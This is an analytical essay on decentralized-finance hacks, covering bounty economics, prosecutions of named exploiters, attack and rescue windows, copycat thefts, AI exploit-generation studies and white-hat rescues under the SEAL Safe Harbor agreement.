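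The 10% rule can discourage honest researchers from examining smaller protocols. In the earlier example, each working exploit cost $200,000 to find, so a thief who kept half needed an average haul of $400,000. A bounty hunter with the same costs would need $2 million at risk, so contracts holding sums in between would be profitable only for the thief. Some bounty programs reduce this problem with a minimum payment, but many small projects offer nothing, and some can't be reached. When Xiao and colleagues' agents found two new flaws in 2025, one developer never answered and the researchers could find no way to contact the other.

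Lower search costs would reduce both thresholds and shrink that gap in dollars, but the threshold for an honest searcher would still be five times as high as the attacker's.

Protocols also offer "bounties" to thieves after an exploit. The exchange protocol KyberSwap offered one in 2023, asking for 90% of its money back. Detektor's *Canadian Crypto Fugitive Slips Dragnet in Serbia Surfaces in Bosnia* (2026) calls this common practice and says that a thief who accepts can avoid consequences. That last claim seems too strong, because a victim who promises not to sue still can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

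### How likely was prison?

In 2022, exploiting decentralized finance did not seem very legally risky. Schwartz (2022), in *‘This is the jungle’*, quotes the co-founder of an investment platform asking where else one could "steal really large amounts of money with no recourse". American prosecutors have since brought several cases, and three of the best known had very different outcomes.

Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, stole about $12 million from two exchange protocols, Crema Finance and Nirvana Finance, in July 2022. He had led a bug bounty program at Amazon, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Crema Finance and Nirvana Finance hacker sentenced to three years imprisonment*, so he knew that hackers could be paid to report flaws. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud, and in April 2024 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The IRS's *Former security engineer sentenced to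 three years in prison* (2024) describes his conviction as the first for hacking a smart contract, almost eight years after The DAO was hacked. Ahmed also forfeited about $12.3 million and owed more than $5 million in restitution.

But prosecutors might never have charged him with robbing Nirvana. CoinDesk's *Hacker Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison for Stealing Over $12M* (2024) reports that, according to his lawyers, he voluntarily confessed to it when he was already under indictment for the other theft and had been offered a plea deal.

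Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from the lending and trading protocol Mango Markets in October 2022. He traded with himself to raise the price of Mango's token, then borrowed against it. He publicly defended this as a legal trading strategy. He returned $67 million under a settlement, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. Mango Labs still sued him for $47 million, even though Mango's voters had approved the settlement, as Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up* explains. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud, but a federal judge later overturned the convictions.

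In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions, partly because prosecutors had not shown that an essential part of the crime took place in the Southern District of New York. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the thin connections to the district: a contractor's staff in Manhattan had helped to detect the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw money. The judge also acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he had not lied to anyone. Mango had no terms of service, no evidence showed that its "borrow" function required repayment, and the software had measured the value of his collateral itself.

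Prosecutors could still retry the two commodities charges (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). They have also appealed the acquittal, arguing in a brief filed on December 22, 2025, that "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that Mango's user guide said so (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*). The appeal still appears to be undecided. Eisenberg has been serving a four-year sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him over Mango.

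After his case, the law is least certain for price manipulation, where an attacker can argue they only traded. Ahmed's guilty plea doesn't settle that question because he never tested the argument at trial.

Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian with a master's degree in mathematics, is still at large as far as is publicly known. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* accuses him of taking about $65 million from KyberSwap and another protocol, Indexed Finance, between 2021 and 2023. KyberSwap's 10% offer was worth nearly $5 million. According to Detektor, the attacker rejected it and demanded control of the entire platform, offering to repay half of investors' losses. Prosecutors treat that as attempted extortion.

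Serbian police arrested Medjedovic in 2024 at the request of the Netherlands, where he had allegedly carried out the KyberSwap theft from a hotel. A Belgrade court refused to extradite him because Dutch prosecutors had not sufficiently proved he was the attacker, and because the alleged crimes carried too light a sentence in Serbia to qualify. He left custody in November 2024 after 105 days. Two months later, American prosecutors believed he was in Bosnia, where police have since tried and failed to arrest him.

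These cases include only thieves who were identified, so they can't be used to estimate the odds of arrest. But they show how much the expected penalty depends on who the thief is and where they live. It is probably close to zero for the North Korean units blamed for the largest thefts. Medjedovic has so far spent about three months in jail and lived under false names, with a fortune that is hard to spend. Investigators are still tracing his money, and they noticed when millions of dollars of it moved in the last days of 2025.

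## How long does a flaw survive before someone exploits it?

The cost of searching also affects how long a flaw lasts. When that cost is high, a flaw can stay in public view for years next to the money it exposes. Published figures range from minutes to almost five years, partly because they measure four different intervals:

- Deployment to exploit is the time from a contract's launch to the first theft. It is the easiest to measure.
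- The attack window is the time from the moment a flaw becomes exploitable to its first exploitation. It can start long after launch, for example when an upgrade introduces the flaw.
- The rescue window is the time between the first visible sign of an attack and the loss of the funds.
- The copycat gap is the time from the first attack to the next one that uses the same flaw, on the same contract or on one with similar code.

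Defenders can use a long attack window to find the flaw themselves, but a long rescue window helps only if someone notices the attack coming and can stop it.

*All Your Tokens are Belong to Us* (2024) measures a flaw's survival from the creation of the contract. By that measure, the flaw in the protocol Visor survived less than three months and the one in Anyswap survived 210 days. The paper concludes that there is often time to find and patch a flaw. That's probably true, but a new contract isn't worth robbing until people start using it, so a thief may have had nothing to gain for part of Anyswap's 210 days.

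### Truebit and Nomad

Truebit is a system for running computations outside Ethereum and checking the results on it. It launched in April 2021, according to the security company Cantina. On January 8, 2026, a thief exploited a flaw in how one of its contracts priced Truebit's token and took 8,535 ether, worth about $26 million. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) reports that the code had been vulnerable since launch and that the contract had once held almost 44,000 ether. A thief who found the flaw when the contract held that much could have taken about five times as much.

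DL News' *Truebit hit by $26m exploit as attackers increasingly target older DeFi protocols* found no public record of a Truebit audit. Years without a theft are good evidence of security only if capable people spent those years looking for flaws, and the blockchain doesn't show whether they did. Cantina notes that people often treat a long life on the blockchain as a sign of security.

The Nomad bridge lost about $190 million on August 1, 2022. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* explains that a routine upgrade had made the bridge treat an empty value as trusted, so it accepted withdrawal messages that nobody had approved. Halborn dates the upgrade to June 21, so the flaw existed for 41 days before the attack. Counting from the bridge's launch would give a longer interval, most of it from before the flaw existed.

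| | Truebit | Nomad |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment to exploit | Over 4½ years | More than 41 days |
| Attack window | About the same | 41 days |
| First theft | About $26 million | About $2.3 million |
| Copycats | Another theft soon after, just under $300,000 | Many within hours, bringing the total to about $190 million |

Tong points out in *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack* that nobody had audited the changed code, and argues that anyone could have found it fairly easily by comparing the live contracts with the audited versions. That would have left only a small amount of code to search, but the searcher would still have had to recognize the mistake.

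### Measuring attack windows by replaying exploits

Truebit and Nomad are unusually well documented. For most thefts, nobody has published the date the flaw became exploitable, but researchers can sometimes work it out from the blockchain. Gervais and Zhou (2025) did this in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* to find out whether A1, their AI system for writing exploits, would have been fast enough to find flaws before the thieves did.

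Researchers ran a working exploit for each past theft against copies of the blockchain as it stood at earlier blocks. If the exploit worked on a copy, the flaw already existed at that block. Testing every block would take too long, so they used a binary search, which tests the middle of the range, discards half, and repeats. About 24 tests are enough to find one block among ten million.

This worked for 19 of their 36 incidents. In the others, the exploit depended on outside conditions that they could not reliably reproduce. Although they name 19 incidents, they calculate their percentages from 18. Of those 18 windows, 15 (83%) lasted more than an hour. Half seem to have lasted more than 24 hours. They write "24 days", but that is inconsistent with their simulation results.

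A binary search finds the right block only if the exploit would have worked continuously from then on, but some exploits depend on prices or balances that go up and down. The scripts may also use fixed amounts suited to the day of the theft, so they could fail on an earlier day when a smaller theft would have succeeded. The measured window would then be too short.

The method also can't show when the thief discovered the flaw. Gervais and Zhou at one point describe the attack window as the time between discovery and exploitation, but they measured it from when the flaw became exploitable. The thief might have found the flaw on the day of the attack, or found it early and waited for the contract to hold more money.

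### What does a week's delay cost?

Gervais and Zhou then used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how often A1 would have finished in time. Each of 100,000 trials randomly paired one of A1's running times with one of the measured windows, and succeeded if the running time was shorter than the window. To represent a late start, they subtracted the delay from the window before comparing the two.

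With no delay, A1 finished in time in 86% to 89% of trials, depending on the language model it used. The choice of model made little difference because even the slowest, OpenAI's o3-pro, took 34 minutes on average, and most windows were longer than that.

The paper's abstract gives this probability as between 6% and 21% after a delay of a week, but this range measures something different from the first. The first range covers timing alone, as if every run produced a working exploit. The second is the probability that A1 finishes in time multiplied by the probability that it produces a working exploit at all. Comparing the two therefore overstates the effect of the delay, making it seem that waiting a week removes at least three quarters of the chance.

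For o3-pro, the second probability was 54.2%, so its combined chance with no delay was about 0.859 × 0.542, or 46.5%. The table below lists the paper's combined figures for o3-pro, followed by the same figures divided by 54.2% to isolate the effect of timing. The last column shows these shares as numbers of windows, which were worked out using the other models' results as well.

| Delay before the search starts | In time and successful | In time | Windows longer than the delay (of 18) |
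|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 86% | 18 |
| 1 hour | 45.3% | 84% | 15 |
| 6 hours | 38.1% | 70% | 13 |
| 12 hours | 30.0% | 55% | 10 |
| 1 day | 27.0% | 50% | 9 |
| 3 days | 24.0% | 44% | 8 |
| 7 days | 21.0% | 39% | 7 |

The correct comparison for o3-pro is therefore between 46.5% and 21.0%, or between 86% and 39% for timing alone. Either way, waiting a week reduces the chance by a little over half. The other models' chances fall by nearly the same proportion.

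The table also shows that the "24 days" figure must be wrong. If half of the windows had lasted more than 24 days, at least half of the searches would still have been in time after a week, and o3-pro's combined figure would have stayed at or above about 27% until then, but it falls to 27% after one day.

Half of the windows closed within a day, but only two more closed in the next six days. A defender would have lost very little by waiting an hour but a lot by waiting a day. After the first day, waiting until the end of the week would have added relatively little to the loss.

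All of this is based on 18 windows. Gervais and Zhou report margins of error of about 0.2 percentage points, but these reflect only the randomness of the simulation and would shrink if it ran for longer. The uncertainty from having so few incidents is far larger. If 9 of 18 windows lasted more than a day, a standard 95% interval for the true share would run from about 29% to 71%. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) counts 871 attacks in DeFiHackLabs, so many more windows could be measured, at least where the scripts can be replayed.

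### How much warning do defenders get?

The most detailed figures on rescue windows come from Zhou and colleagues' survey of incidents from 2018 to 2022. An attacker often puts a contract on the blockchain to carry out the theft, then calls it in a later transaction. Zhou and colleagues measured the time between those two transactions, when the contract is publicly visible and the money is still in place.

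In 103 attacks, or 56%, the attacker deployed a contract in an earlier transaction, which could have warned defenders. In the others, the attacker either did everything in a single transaction or didn't need a contract, so defenders had no such warning.

Defenders had a rescue window in 34 of the 46 attacks where only the protocol's design was at fault, as in price manipulation. The windows in this group averaged about one hour, with a standard deviation of 4.1 hours and a maximum of 26.5 hours. The large standard deviation suggests that a few long windows raised the average and that most defenders would have had much less than an hour. The longest window in the whole survey, at the protocol Formation.Fi, lasted about 25 days.

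Defenders were too slow to use most of this time. Of the victims, 87 had an emergency pause, which lets the protocol's team halt its contracts, but only 51 used it within 48 hours of the start of the attack. One used it within the first hour, and another 24 within six hours. The rescue window had already closed when the attack began, so these pauses could protect only what the thief had left behind.

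Zhou and colleagues knew of no tool that could analyze an attacker's contract quickly enough to intervene, and they suggest this may be why attackers had not bothered to combine the two steps. If so, rescue windows could shrink as soon as defenders learn to use them. In at least 18 of the attacks, the first in July 2021, attackers were already hiding part of what they did by bypassing the public queue.

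The length of a rescue window also depends on which event counts as the first visible sign. Anyone could see the Drift thieves' worthless token several weeks before the theft, so the window was that long if the token counts. But people create worthless tokens all the time, and only someone who had guessed the plan would have recognized this one as a warning. If the first sign was the use of the fake collateral, Drift had at most 12 minutes.

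### Copycats

Once a theft is on the ledger, anyone can study how it worked, though copying the Nomad theft took little study. After the first thief took 100 bitcoin-backed tokens, worth about $2.3 million, others found that they could resend the same transaction with their own address in it. Blockworks' *Nomad Token Bridge Raided for $190M in ‘Frenzied Free-For-All’* cites Sam Sun, then head of security at the investment firm Paradigm, who explained that the thieves didn't need to know anything about Solidity, the language of most Ethereum contracts.

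Halborn found four thefts of 100 tokens each in a single block, together worth about $9 million, or 5% of the total loss. These early thefts were a very visible warning before much of the other 95% was taken, but the bridge still lost nearly everything. Some of the people who took money said they were protecting it, or at least gave it back. Within days, 86 wallets had returned over $32 million, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Crypto Firm Offers Hackers Bounty After Crypto Heist*.

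Copycats also attacked Truebit. DL News describes a second exploit shortly after the first, and Protos reports that bots replicated the attack. These copycats got far less than Nomad's because the first thief had already taken most of the money. How much a copycat can steal depends on whether the original exploit empties the contract at once.

A thief can also use the same idea against a different contract. DeFi developers often copy one another's code, including its flaws. Zhou and colleagues compared the machine code of the contracts in their survey and found 27 incidents in which the victim's contract was at least 80% similar to one from an earlier incident. Only three of these were exact matches. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025) reports that 9.7% of the 298 attacks it covers involved identical code on more than one blockchain.

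This kind of copying takes longer because the thief has to find a similar contract first. In May 2021, an attacker made $45 million from the protocol PancakeBunny. Attackers robbed three of its imitators in a similar way within about two weeks. Zhou and colleagues inferred from this pace that attackers didn't yet have automated tools for finding and robbing similar contracts.

By 2023, the gap could be much shorter. *DeFiScreener* (2026) describes two projects, Utopia and FFIST, that shared the same faulty function. Attackers hit both on July 20, 2023, seven hours apart. As the paper points out, FFIST's defenders could have used those hours to check for the flaw, but they would have had to hear about the Utopia theft, understand it and respond in that time.

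These cases are weak evidence that the time to exploitation fell from two weeks in 2021 to hours in 2022 and 2023. Nomad's copycats in 2022 were robbing the same contract, which was much easier than finding another vulnerable one. Without Nomad, the evidence is one cluster of thefts in 2021 and one pair in 2023, and each is in the literature because it was striking.

### Flaws that never enter the data

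Every attack window in Gervais and Zhou's sample belongs to a flaw that someone eventually exploited, so the sample leaves out flaws that no one has exploited yet. Truebit's flaw, for example, had survived for over four and a half years by January 7, 2026, but it could not have appeared in any dataset of attack windows until it was exploited the next day. It would then have been one of the longest entries.

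Suppose ten contracts launch with a flaw on the same day. Thieves exploit five within a month, and the other five are still untouched three years later. A study of only the thefts would find that flaws last less than a month, even though half of them lasted at least three years.

Flaws can also stop mattering without a theft, since a white hat may report one privately or people may stop using the contract. *Mining Characteristics of Vulnerable Smart Contracts Across Lifecycle Stages* (2025) found that one large class of vulnerable contracts had a median lifespan of about 34 days, although around 10% lasted more than 1,400 days. Many flaws probably remained after everyone had lost interest in the contract.

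An average can mislead when lifetimes vary this much. The same is true of ordinary software. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study in which the median time until someone published exploit code was 2 days and the mean was 91 days.

The windows also date from a period when, as far as anyone knows, only people with conventional tools were searching for flaws. Gervais and Zhou's simulation assumes that only defenders have A1, and they acknowledge that past data would no longer apply if attackers had it too. Their result is best understood as an estimate of how much time slow attackers left for a fast defender, not as a prediction of who would win if both sides were fast.

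### Are the windows getting shorter?

If thieves were using AI agents to find flaws, the average age of an exploited flaw could easily rise at first, because the agents would find flaws that people had overlooked for years. The average might fall later, as the agents found new flaws sooner.

Suppose that a hundred flaws in new contracts used to last ten days each before thieves exploited them, and that better tools cut this to one day. Suppose the tools also help thieves exploit twenty flaws in old contracts, each 1,500 days old. The average age of an exploited flaw would then rise from 10 days to about 251, even though thieves were exploiting flaws in new contracts ten times as fast.

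A better test would follow all the contracts launched in a given month and count how many lose money to thieves in their first week, first month and so on. If attackers are finding the same flaws sooner, early thefts should rise from one month's group to the next and later thefts should fall. If both rise, the likelier explanation is worse code or more thieves. Two further signs would be shorter rescue windows, because attackers would be combining their steps, and shorter copycat gaps, because they would be searching for similar contracts automatically.

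None of the studies above follows contracts in this way, and their data are getting old. The data in Zhou and colleagues' survey end in April 2022, and Gervais and Zhou's data on thefts end in April 2025.

Reports from 2026 show a run of thefts from old contracts. Within days of the Truebit theft, Protos reported an attack on Futureswap, a trading platform that seemed abandoned and had lost around $1 million in a month. In June, according to the analytics firm Nominis' *Monthly Report* (2026), attackers exploited retired code at Raydium, Thetanuts and Aztec Connect. Nobody had the power to change Aztec's contract, even to patch the flaw.

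Some security firms attribute this to AI. Gabi Urrutia of Halborn says in DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* that AI has made searching old contracts cheaper and faster. He calls Truebit a likely candidate for AI involvement, though nobody has confirmed it. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that the tracing firm Chainalysis found the Truebit attacker had hit a smaller protocol twelve days earlier and seemed to be searching methodically.

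Attackers would be likely to search old code methodically if searching had become easier. But DeFi is also several years older than it was in 2021, so there are many more old contracts to rob, and thefts from them would become more common even if attackers worked exactly as before. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to divide the number of thefts from old contracts by the number of old contracts that still hold money.

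There is even less evidence for new contracts. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues' agents found two new flaws, and a real attacker exploited one of them four days after the agents found it. But this is a single case, and nobody knows how the attacker found the flaw.

The evidence on copying is more suggestive. Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken told DL News that his firm sees identical exploit attempts against several contracts at the same time, and that attackers now probe thousands of contracts in minutes. If that is common, the delay between the first exploit and its copies on similar contracts has in some cases fallen to almost nothing, and news of the first theft would arrive too late to help the other victims. Ordinary scripts could do this too, so it isn't good evidence that attackers are using AI.

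On balance, the data from 2025 and 2026 don't establish that attack windows are shrinking. They are consistent with attackers clearing a backlog of old flaws, which would make the average window longer for a while.

If attackers did run agents on every contract as soon as it launched, the time to fix a flaw could become very short, but how short would depend on the type of flaw. A contract that is flawed from the start isn't worth robbing until it attracts deposits, so its owners would have at least that long. They wouldn't have that delay if an upgrade introduced the flaw to a contract that already held deposits. In mid-2025, A1's slowest model needed about half an hour per contract. If an attacker had been running an agent that fast on every upgrade, and the agent had recognized the flaw, Nomad would have had less than an hour instead of 41 days.

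## When have white hats saved the money?

White hats can save the money in a flawed contract by reporting the flaw privately so that the protocol's developers can fix it. They can also use the flaw themselves to move the money to safety before a thief finds the flaw, or race a thief who has already started. Some people take the money first, describe themselves as white hats, and then negotiate its return. News reports often describe all of these as rescues, but the money's owners agree in advance to only some of them.

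### Private reports

In July 2019 the security researcher samczsun (the pseudonym of Sam Sun, who later explained the Nomad thefts) found a flaw in the trading protocol 0x that let an attacker trade with other people's assets. According to the crypto news site ChainCatcher, the 0x team shut the protocol down, fixed the flaw, deployed a new version and paid samczsun $100,000. The team made all the decisions, and nobody had to touch the customers' assets.

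This is the best outcome for the owners, but the finder must be able to reach a team that can stop or replace the contract. A white hat interviewed by ChainCatcher calls finding the actual developers the biggest challenge, and describes the fear that a thief will take the funds before the warning arrives. Replacing the contract may also be impossible, since many contracts have no proxy. If nobody can change or stop a contract, the only way to protect the money is to take it out.

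### Lien Finance: seven hours to move $9.6 million

On September 15, 2020, samczsun was looking through new contracts and noticed one that held over 25,000 ether, worth about $9.6 million. Anyone could create its tokens for free and exchange them for the ether. samczsun and several of the people who helped with the rescue describe it in *Escaping the Dark Forest*.

The contract belonged to Lien Finance, whose developers were anonymous. Lien had a public chat channel, but its administrators might have been fans instead of developers, and telling the wrong person would have exposed the flaw. So samczsun tried to reach Lien through ConsenSys Diligence and CertiK, the two security firms listed on Lien's website as auditors of its code. An auditor at Diligence had just gone to bed when a roommate told them that samczsun was asking for help in a public channel. CertiK's American staff were asleep,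 so another helper reached its staff in China through group chats. CertiK's head of engineering helped to contact Lien and confirm that its developers were genuine.

The rescuers had two obvious options, and both were dangerous. Lien could publicly tell its users to withdraw, but thieves would read the warning too. The rescuers could instead use the flaw to move the money to safety, but a bot could copy their transaction from the public mempool and take the money first. This had happened less than three weeks earlier to Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020), who describe in *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* how they tried to recover tokens that someone had accidentally sent to an exchange contract, where anyone could claim them, and lost them to bots.

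The rescuers therefore needed to bypass the mempool. They asked SparkPool, one of the mining pools that assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time, to include their transactions without broadcasting them. SparkPool had been working on a service for this but had never tested it. Its developers finished it in two hours, then spent some time fixing bugs.

Lien's team decided that a public warning or an ordinary rescue would be too risky, and gave permission for the private one. The rescuers sent four transactions and waited a few minutes, or about 15 blocks, for SparkPool to mine a block. The transactions gave Lien's team the tokens it needed to withdraw the ether, which it did at once, so the rescuers never held the ether themselves. The operation took seven hours.

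The rescuers spent little of that time understanding the flaw. By the first call with the auditor, samczsun already had a working test of the exploit. They spent much of the night finding the owners, checking everyone's identity and waiting for a private channel. Private channels are now common, so a similar rescue could probably go faster today. But the rescuers had seven hours only because nobody else happened to look at the contract that night, and samczsun had found the flaw in a quick read.

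A protocol that white hats have saved can still be hacked later. For example, an attacker took about $542,000 from Lien on July 24, 2026, according to Verichains' *LIEN FINANCE HACK ANALYSIS*.

### Outrunning a thief: The DAO and Curve

The thief who robbed The DAO on June 17, 2016 stopped after taking 3.6 million ether and left more than 7 million behind. A group of volunteers, later known as the Robin Hood Group, knew they could save the rest only by using the same flaw, and they held back for four days. When other people started exploiting the flaw on June 21, the group drained nearly everything that was left.

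The stolen ether could also be recovered, because The DAO's rules locked withdrawn money for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write a new version of the network's software, which moved the ether into a contract where investors could claim refunds. Most of the network switched to it on July 20. Those who refused continued using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the thief kept the money.

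The Robin Hood Group acted without anyone's permission. Reversing the theft had more support, but it required most of the network to agree to change a ledger that was supposed to be permanent. Ethereum's users were unwilling to do that again for the victims of the Parity wallet failure, so a protocol's developers can't count on a reversal.

A single bot operator can act much faster. On July 30, 2023, thieves began exploiting a bug in Vyper, a programming language that the exchange protocol Curve had used for some of its pools. A trading bot run by someone called c0ffeebabe.eth got ahead of one of the thieves and took 2,879 ether, worth about $5.4 million, which the operator returned to Curve. Other thieves took tens of millions of dollars from Curve's pools the same day.

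The operator alone decided what happened to that money, and only after the bot had taken it. A bot of this kind copies any waiting transaction that would make a profit, so it doesn't need to know about the flaw in advance or even recognize a theft. It can react within seconds to an attack that nobody expected, but it can't stop an attacker who bypasses the public queue, as more and more users do.

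A rescue also looks the same as a theft when it happens, because both use the same flaw to move the same assets to a stranger's account. Observers can tell the difference only if the stranger returns the assets. The bot operator on Avalanche who claimed to be a white hat could have been acting in good faith or taking advantage of an unexpected gain.

### Taking the money first: Liquid Network

Liquid is a network for moving bitcoin quickly. Users lock their bitcoin with a federation of companies and receive tokens that they can redeem one for one. On September 6, 2026, someone used a flaw in the network's software to create about 4,000 tokens with no bitcoin behind them, and redeemed them for bitcoin worth about $320 million. The reserve fell from about 4,205 bitcoin to fewer than 200. The federation's members signed the withdrawal as they would any other, and their keys were never stolen.

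Four hours later the takers attached a public message to a bitcoin transaction: "we are whitehats. contact us on chain". Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack* follows the negotiation with Blockstream, the company that leads Liquid, nearly hour by hour:

- At 02:20 UTC on September 7, the takers offered to return most of the bitcoin and asked Blockstream to confirm the address.
- At 03:30 they told Blockstream to fix the flaw first, and sent an encrypted message with the demand.
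- By 09:19 Blockstream had replied that the computers handling withdrawals were patched.
- At 16:09, just under 26 hours after the theft, the takers returned 3,400 bitcoin. They kept 598.5, about 2.5 of which had been theirs to begin with.

Twice that day, during the negotiation, someone trying to steal the money posed as Blockstream and asked the takers to send the bitcoin to a different address and keep 98 as a reward. Blockstream signed its own messages with a published key, so the takers could tell which were genuine. Lien's rescuers had likewise needed to know whether they were talking to the owners.

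Greig (2026), in *'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft*, describes the remaining bitcoin as a reward, which may have been a fair guess on September 8. But the next day the hackers publicly demanded that Blockstream pay them a 10% bounty out of its own money. Blockstream refused on September 11 because it did not want to set a precedent for extorting open-source developers, according to 品傳媒's *Liquid側鏈遭駭近2個月後補齊缺口 LBTC恢復1:1比特幣足額儲備* (2026). So nobody seems to have agreed to any bounty.

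Refusing to pay on principle probably cost Blockstream money. If the demand meant 10% of everything taken, the company would have paid about 400 bitcoin and got back nearly 600. Instead, the reserve stayed about 600 bitcoin short until November 2, when the last of several payments filled the gap. The federation did not disclose who had paid, but one of its directors said the money came from Blockstream. If both assumptions are right, refusing cost the company about 200 bitcoin, or roughly $16 million. Liquid's users got their full backing back after almost two months, but the last 15% apparently came from Blockstream rather than the self-described white hats.

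TRM Labs values the return at about $272 million and Greig at $266.5 million, and the two figures differ only because of the bitcoin price. PeckShield's $285 million is hard to explain because it implies a price of about $84,000 per coin, while the $320 million figure for the theft implies about $80,000.

It isn't clear whether the people who took the bitcoin were white hats. They contacted Blockstream within hours, sent it details about the flaw, and wanted it fixed before they returned anything, since otherwise someone else could have taken the money again, and thieves don't usually do that. But they could have reported the flaw without taking any bitcoin, because Blockstream had a public address for security reports. Blockstream already knew about at least part of the problem. One of its engineers had written a first fix on August 3, and it had been in the public code since September 2,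 but the network was still running a release from April. The people who took the bitcoin may have learned of the flaw by reading the fix, though nobody has shown that.

Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, doubted that real white hats would drain a bridge before making contact. Bitquery reports that he also suggested the hackers might be well-meaning people who had experimented with recent language models and didn't know how to disclose a flaw responsibly. That is only a guess, but it fits their behavior fairly well until they asked for money.

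### Returns are not rescues

Several other attackers have returned large sums, usually after a mix of threats and offers. Litecoin is an older cryptocurrency that had a flaw in its privacy feature, and its entry comes from the *Litecoin MWEB Security Incident Postmortem*.

| Victim | Taken | Returned | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poly Network, 2021 | About $610 million | Almost all, within about two weeks | The company offered $500,000 and publicly thanked the attacker |
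| Euler, 2023 | About $197 million | Nearly all, within about three weeks | Euler offered to let the attacker keep 10%, then offered $1 million for information leading to an arrest |
| Litecoin, 2026 | About 85,000 litecoin | 99% | An agreed bounty of 850 litecoin, or 1% |
| Liquid Network, 2026 | About 4,000 bitcoin | 85%, within 26 hours | None agreed |

These returns are weak evidence of how well white hats protect DeFi, because in each case the defenders had already lost control of the money. Whether they got it back depended on what the attacker wanted or feared. An attacker who worries about being identified has a reason to accept an offer, but the North Korean units blamed for the largest recent thefts don't have that worry.

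The Litecoin attacker may also have had less to bargain with than the Liquid attacker. Litecoin's miners had coordinated to stop some of the falsely created coins from moving, while the Liquid attacker held real bitcoin that nobody could freeze. This might be why the Litecoin attacker settled for 1% and the Liquid attacker kept 15%, although two cases are far too few to be sure.

### SEAL 911 and the Safe Harbor agreement

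In 2020, samczsun had to find help by posting in a public chat and hoping the right person was awake. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a nonprofit that samczsun later helped found, now runs an emergency service called SEAL 911. Anyone can use the messaging app Telegram to contact its experienced volunteers, who can check a reported flaw, find the developers and help plan a response without announcing the problem publicly.

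SEAL also wrote an agreement, the Whitehat Safe Harbor, to deal with the question of permission. SEAL traces the idea to the Nomad theft, when white hats "stood by, willing to help, but unable to act without legal protection". Some people did take money from Nomad and return it. But many would understandably hesitate, because a rescuer had to copy a theft in public and trust that Nomad, the police and a court would later believe the explanation.

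A protocol that adopts the agreement gives white hats and trading bots advance permission to take money before an attacker does. SEAL's *Safe Harbor for Lawyers* explains that they must send the money to an address the protocol has chosen. The protocol lists the contracts it wants covered, names an emergency contact, and decides whether rescuers must prove who they are and how much it will pay them. SEAL recommends 10% of the rescued sum, up to $1 million. A public registry on the blockchain records these terms, so rescuers can look them up without asking.

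Rescuers must also read and understand the agreement before they act, and they may only intervene in an exploit that someone else has started. SEAL's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* tells anyone who consults it during an attack to contact SEAL 911 instead: "If you have time to read this, you have time to responsibly disclose."

So the agreement would not have covered the Lien rescue, because nobody was attacking Lien. It also would not have covered the people who took Liquid's bitcoin, even if Liquid had signed it, because they started the exploit themselves, which SEAL calls a violation of the agreement. The agreement fits cases like Curve's, in which a bot gets ahead of a thief and its operator has to decide what to do next.

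The recommended reward is modest for a large rescue. Someone who saved $5.4 million, as Curve's bot did, would earn $540,000. Someone who had saved all $190 million at Nomad would have earned $1 million, or about 0.5%. An unscrupulous operator would make more by keeping the money, so the reward mainly helps people who were already inclined to return it but might otherwise not have bothered with a rescue.

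#### Who has adopted it

By 2025, adopters included the exchange protocols Uniswap, PancakeSwap and Balancer, and SEAL put the assets covered at over $16 billion. Around May 2026, the same page gave over $68 billion and more than 20 protocols. SEAL now lists the large lending protocol Aave as an adopter, which may explain much of the increase. These figures measure how much money the agreement covers, not how much anyone has rescued under it.

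Protocols run by voters must hold a vote to adopt the agreement. In *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement*, samczsun, dickson and Alexu propose that ENS, a service that gives blockchain addresses readable names, adopt it. They argue that traditional processes are too slow to save funds during an attack. A vote usually takes days, so a voter-run protocol that hasn't given permission beforehand probably can't give it in time.

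#### What legal risk remains

According to SEAL, the agreement protects rescuers from legal action by the protocol. Prosecutors aren't party to it, and could still decide that a rescuer broke the law by using a flaw to move other people's money. Rescuers must also check for themselves that they are following the law, including in their own country.

It is also unclear how far a vote can bind everyone who has money in a protocol. Adoption is meant to bind the protocol's community as well as its managers, but a depositor who never heard of the vote might dispute that, particularly if the rescue went wrong. In the Mango Markets case, voters approved a settlement, but Mango Labs still sued Eisenberg. Unlike a rescuer, he had taken the money for himself, but he too had relied on a vote to protect him.

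SEAL has helped set up a Whitehat Legal Defense Fund, which suggests that the agreement doesn't remove the legal risk. Some white hats avoid that risk by letting others send the rescue transactions. The one interviewed by ChainCatcher finds flaws and helps plan rescues but doesn't send the transactions, partly because of the responsibility.

### How often do rescues work?

Nobody seems to have measured how often white hats have saved the money. The closest figure, which SEAL's *Safe Harbor for Protocols* takes from the security firm Hacken, is that 20% of stolen assets were recovered in 2023. SEAL hopes to raise that share to nearly 100%.

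The 20% recovery rate for 2023 doesn't measure how often rescues succeed. It covers only money that thieves had already taken, and the recovered share can include funds that attackers gave back or that companies froze. A recovery rate also leaves out money that white hats moved before any theft, as they did with Lien's $9.6 million.

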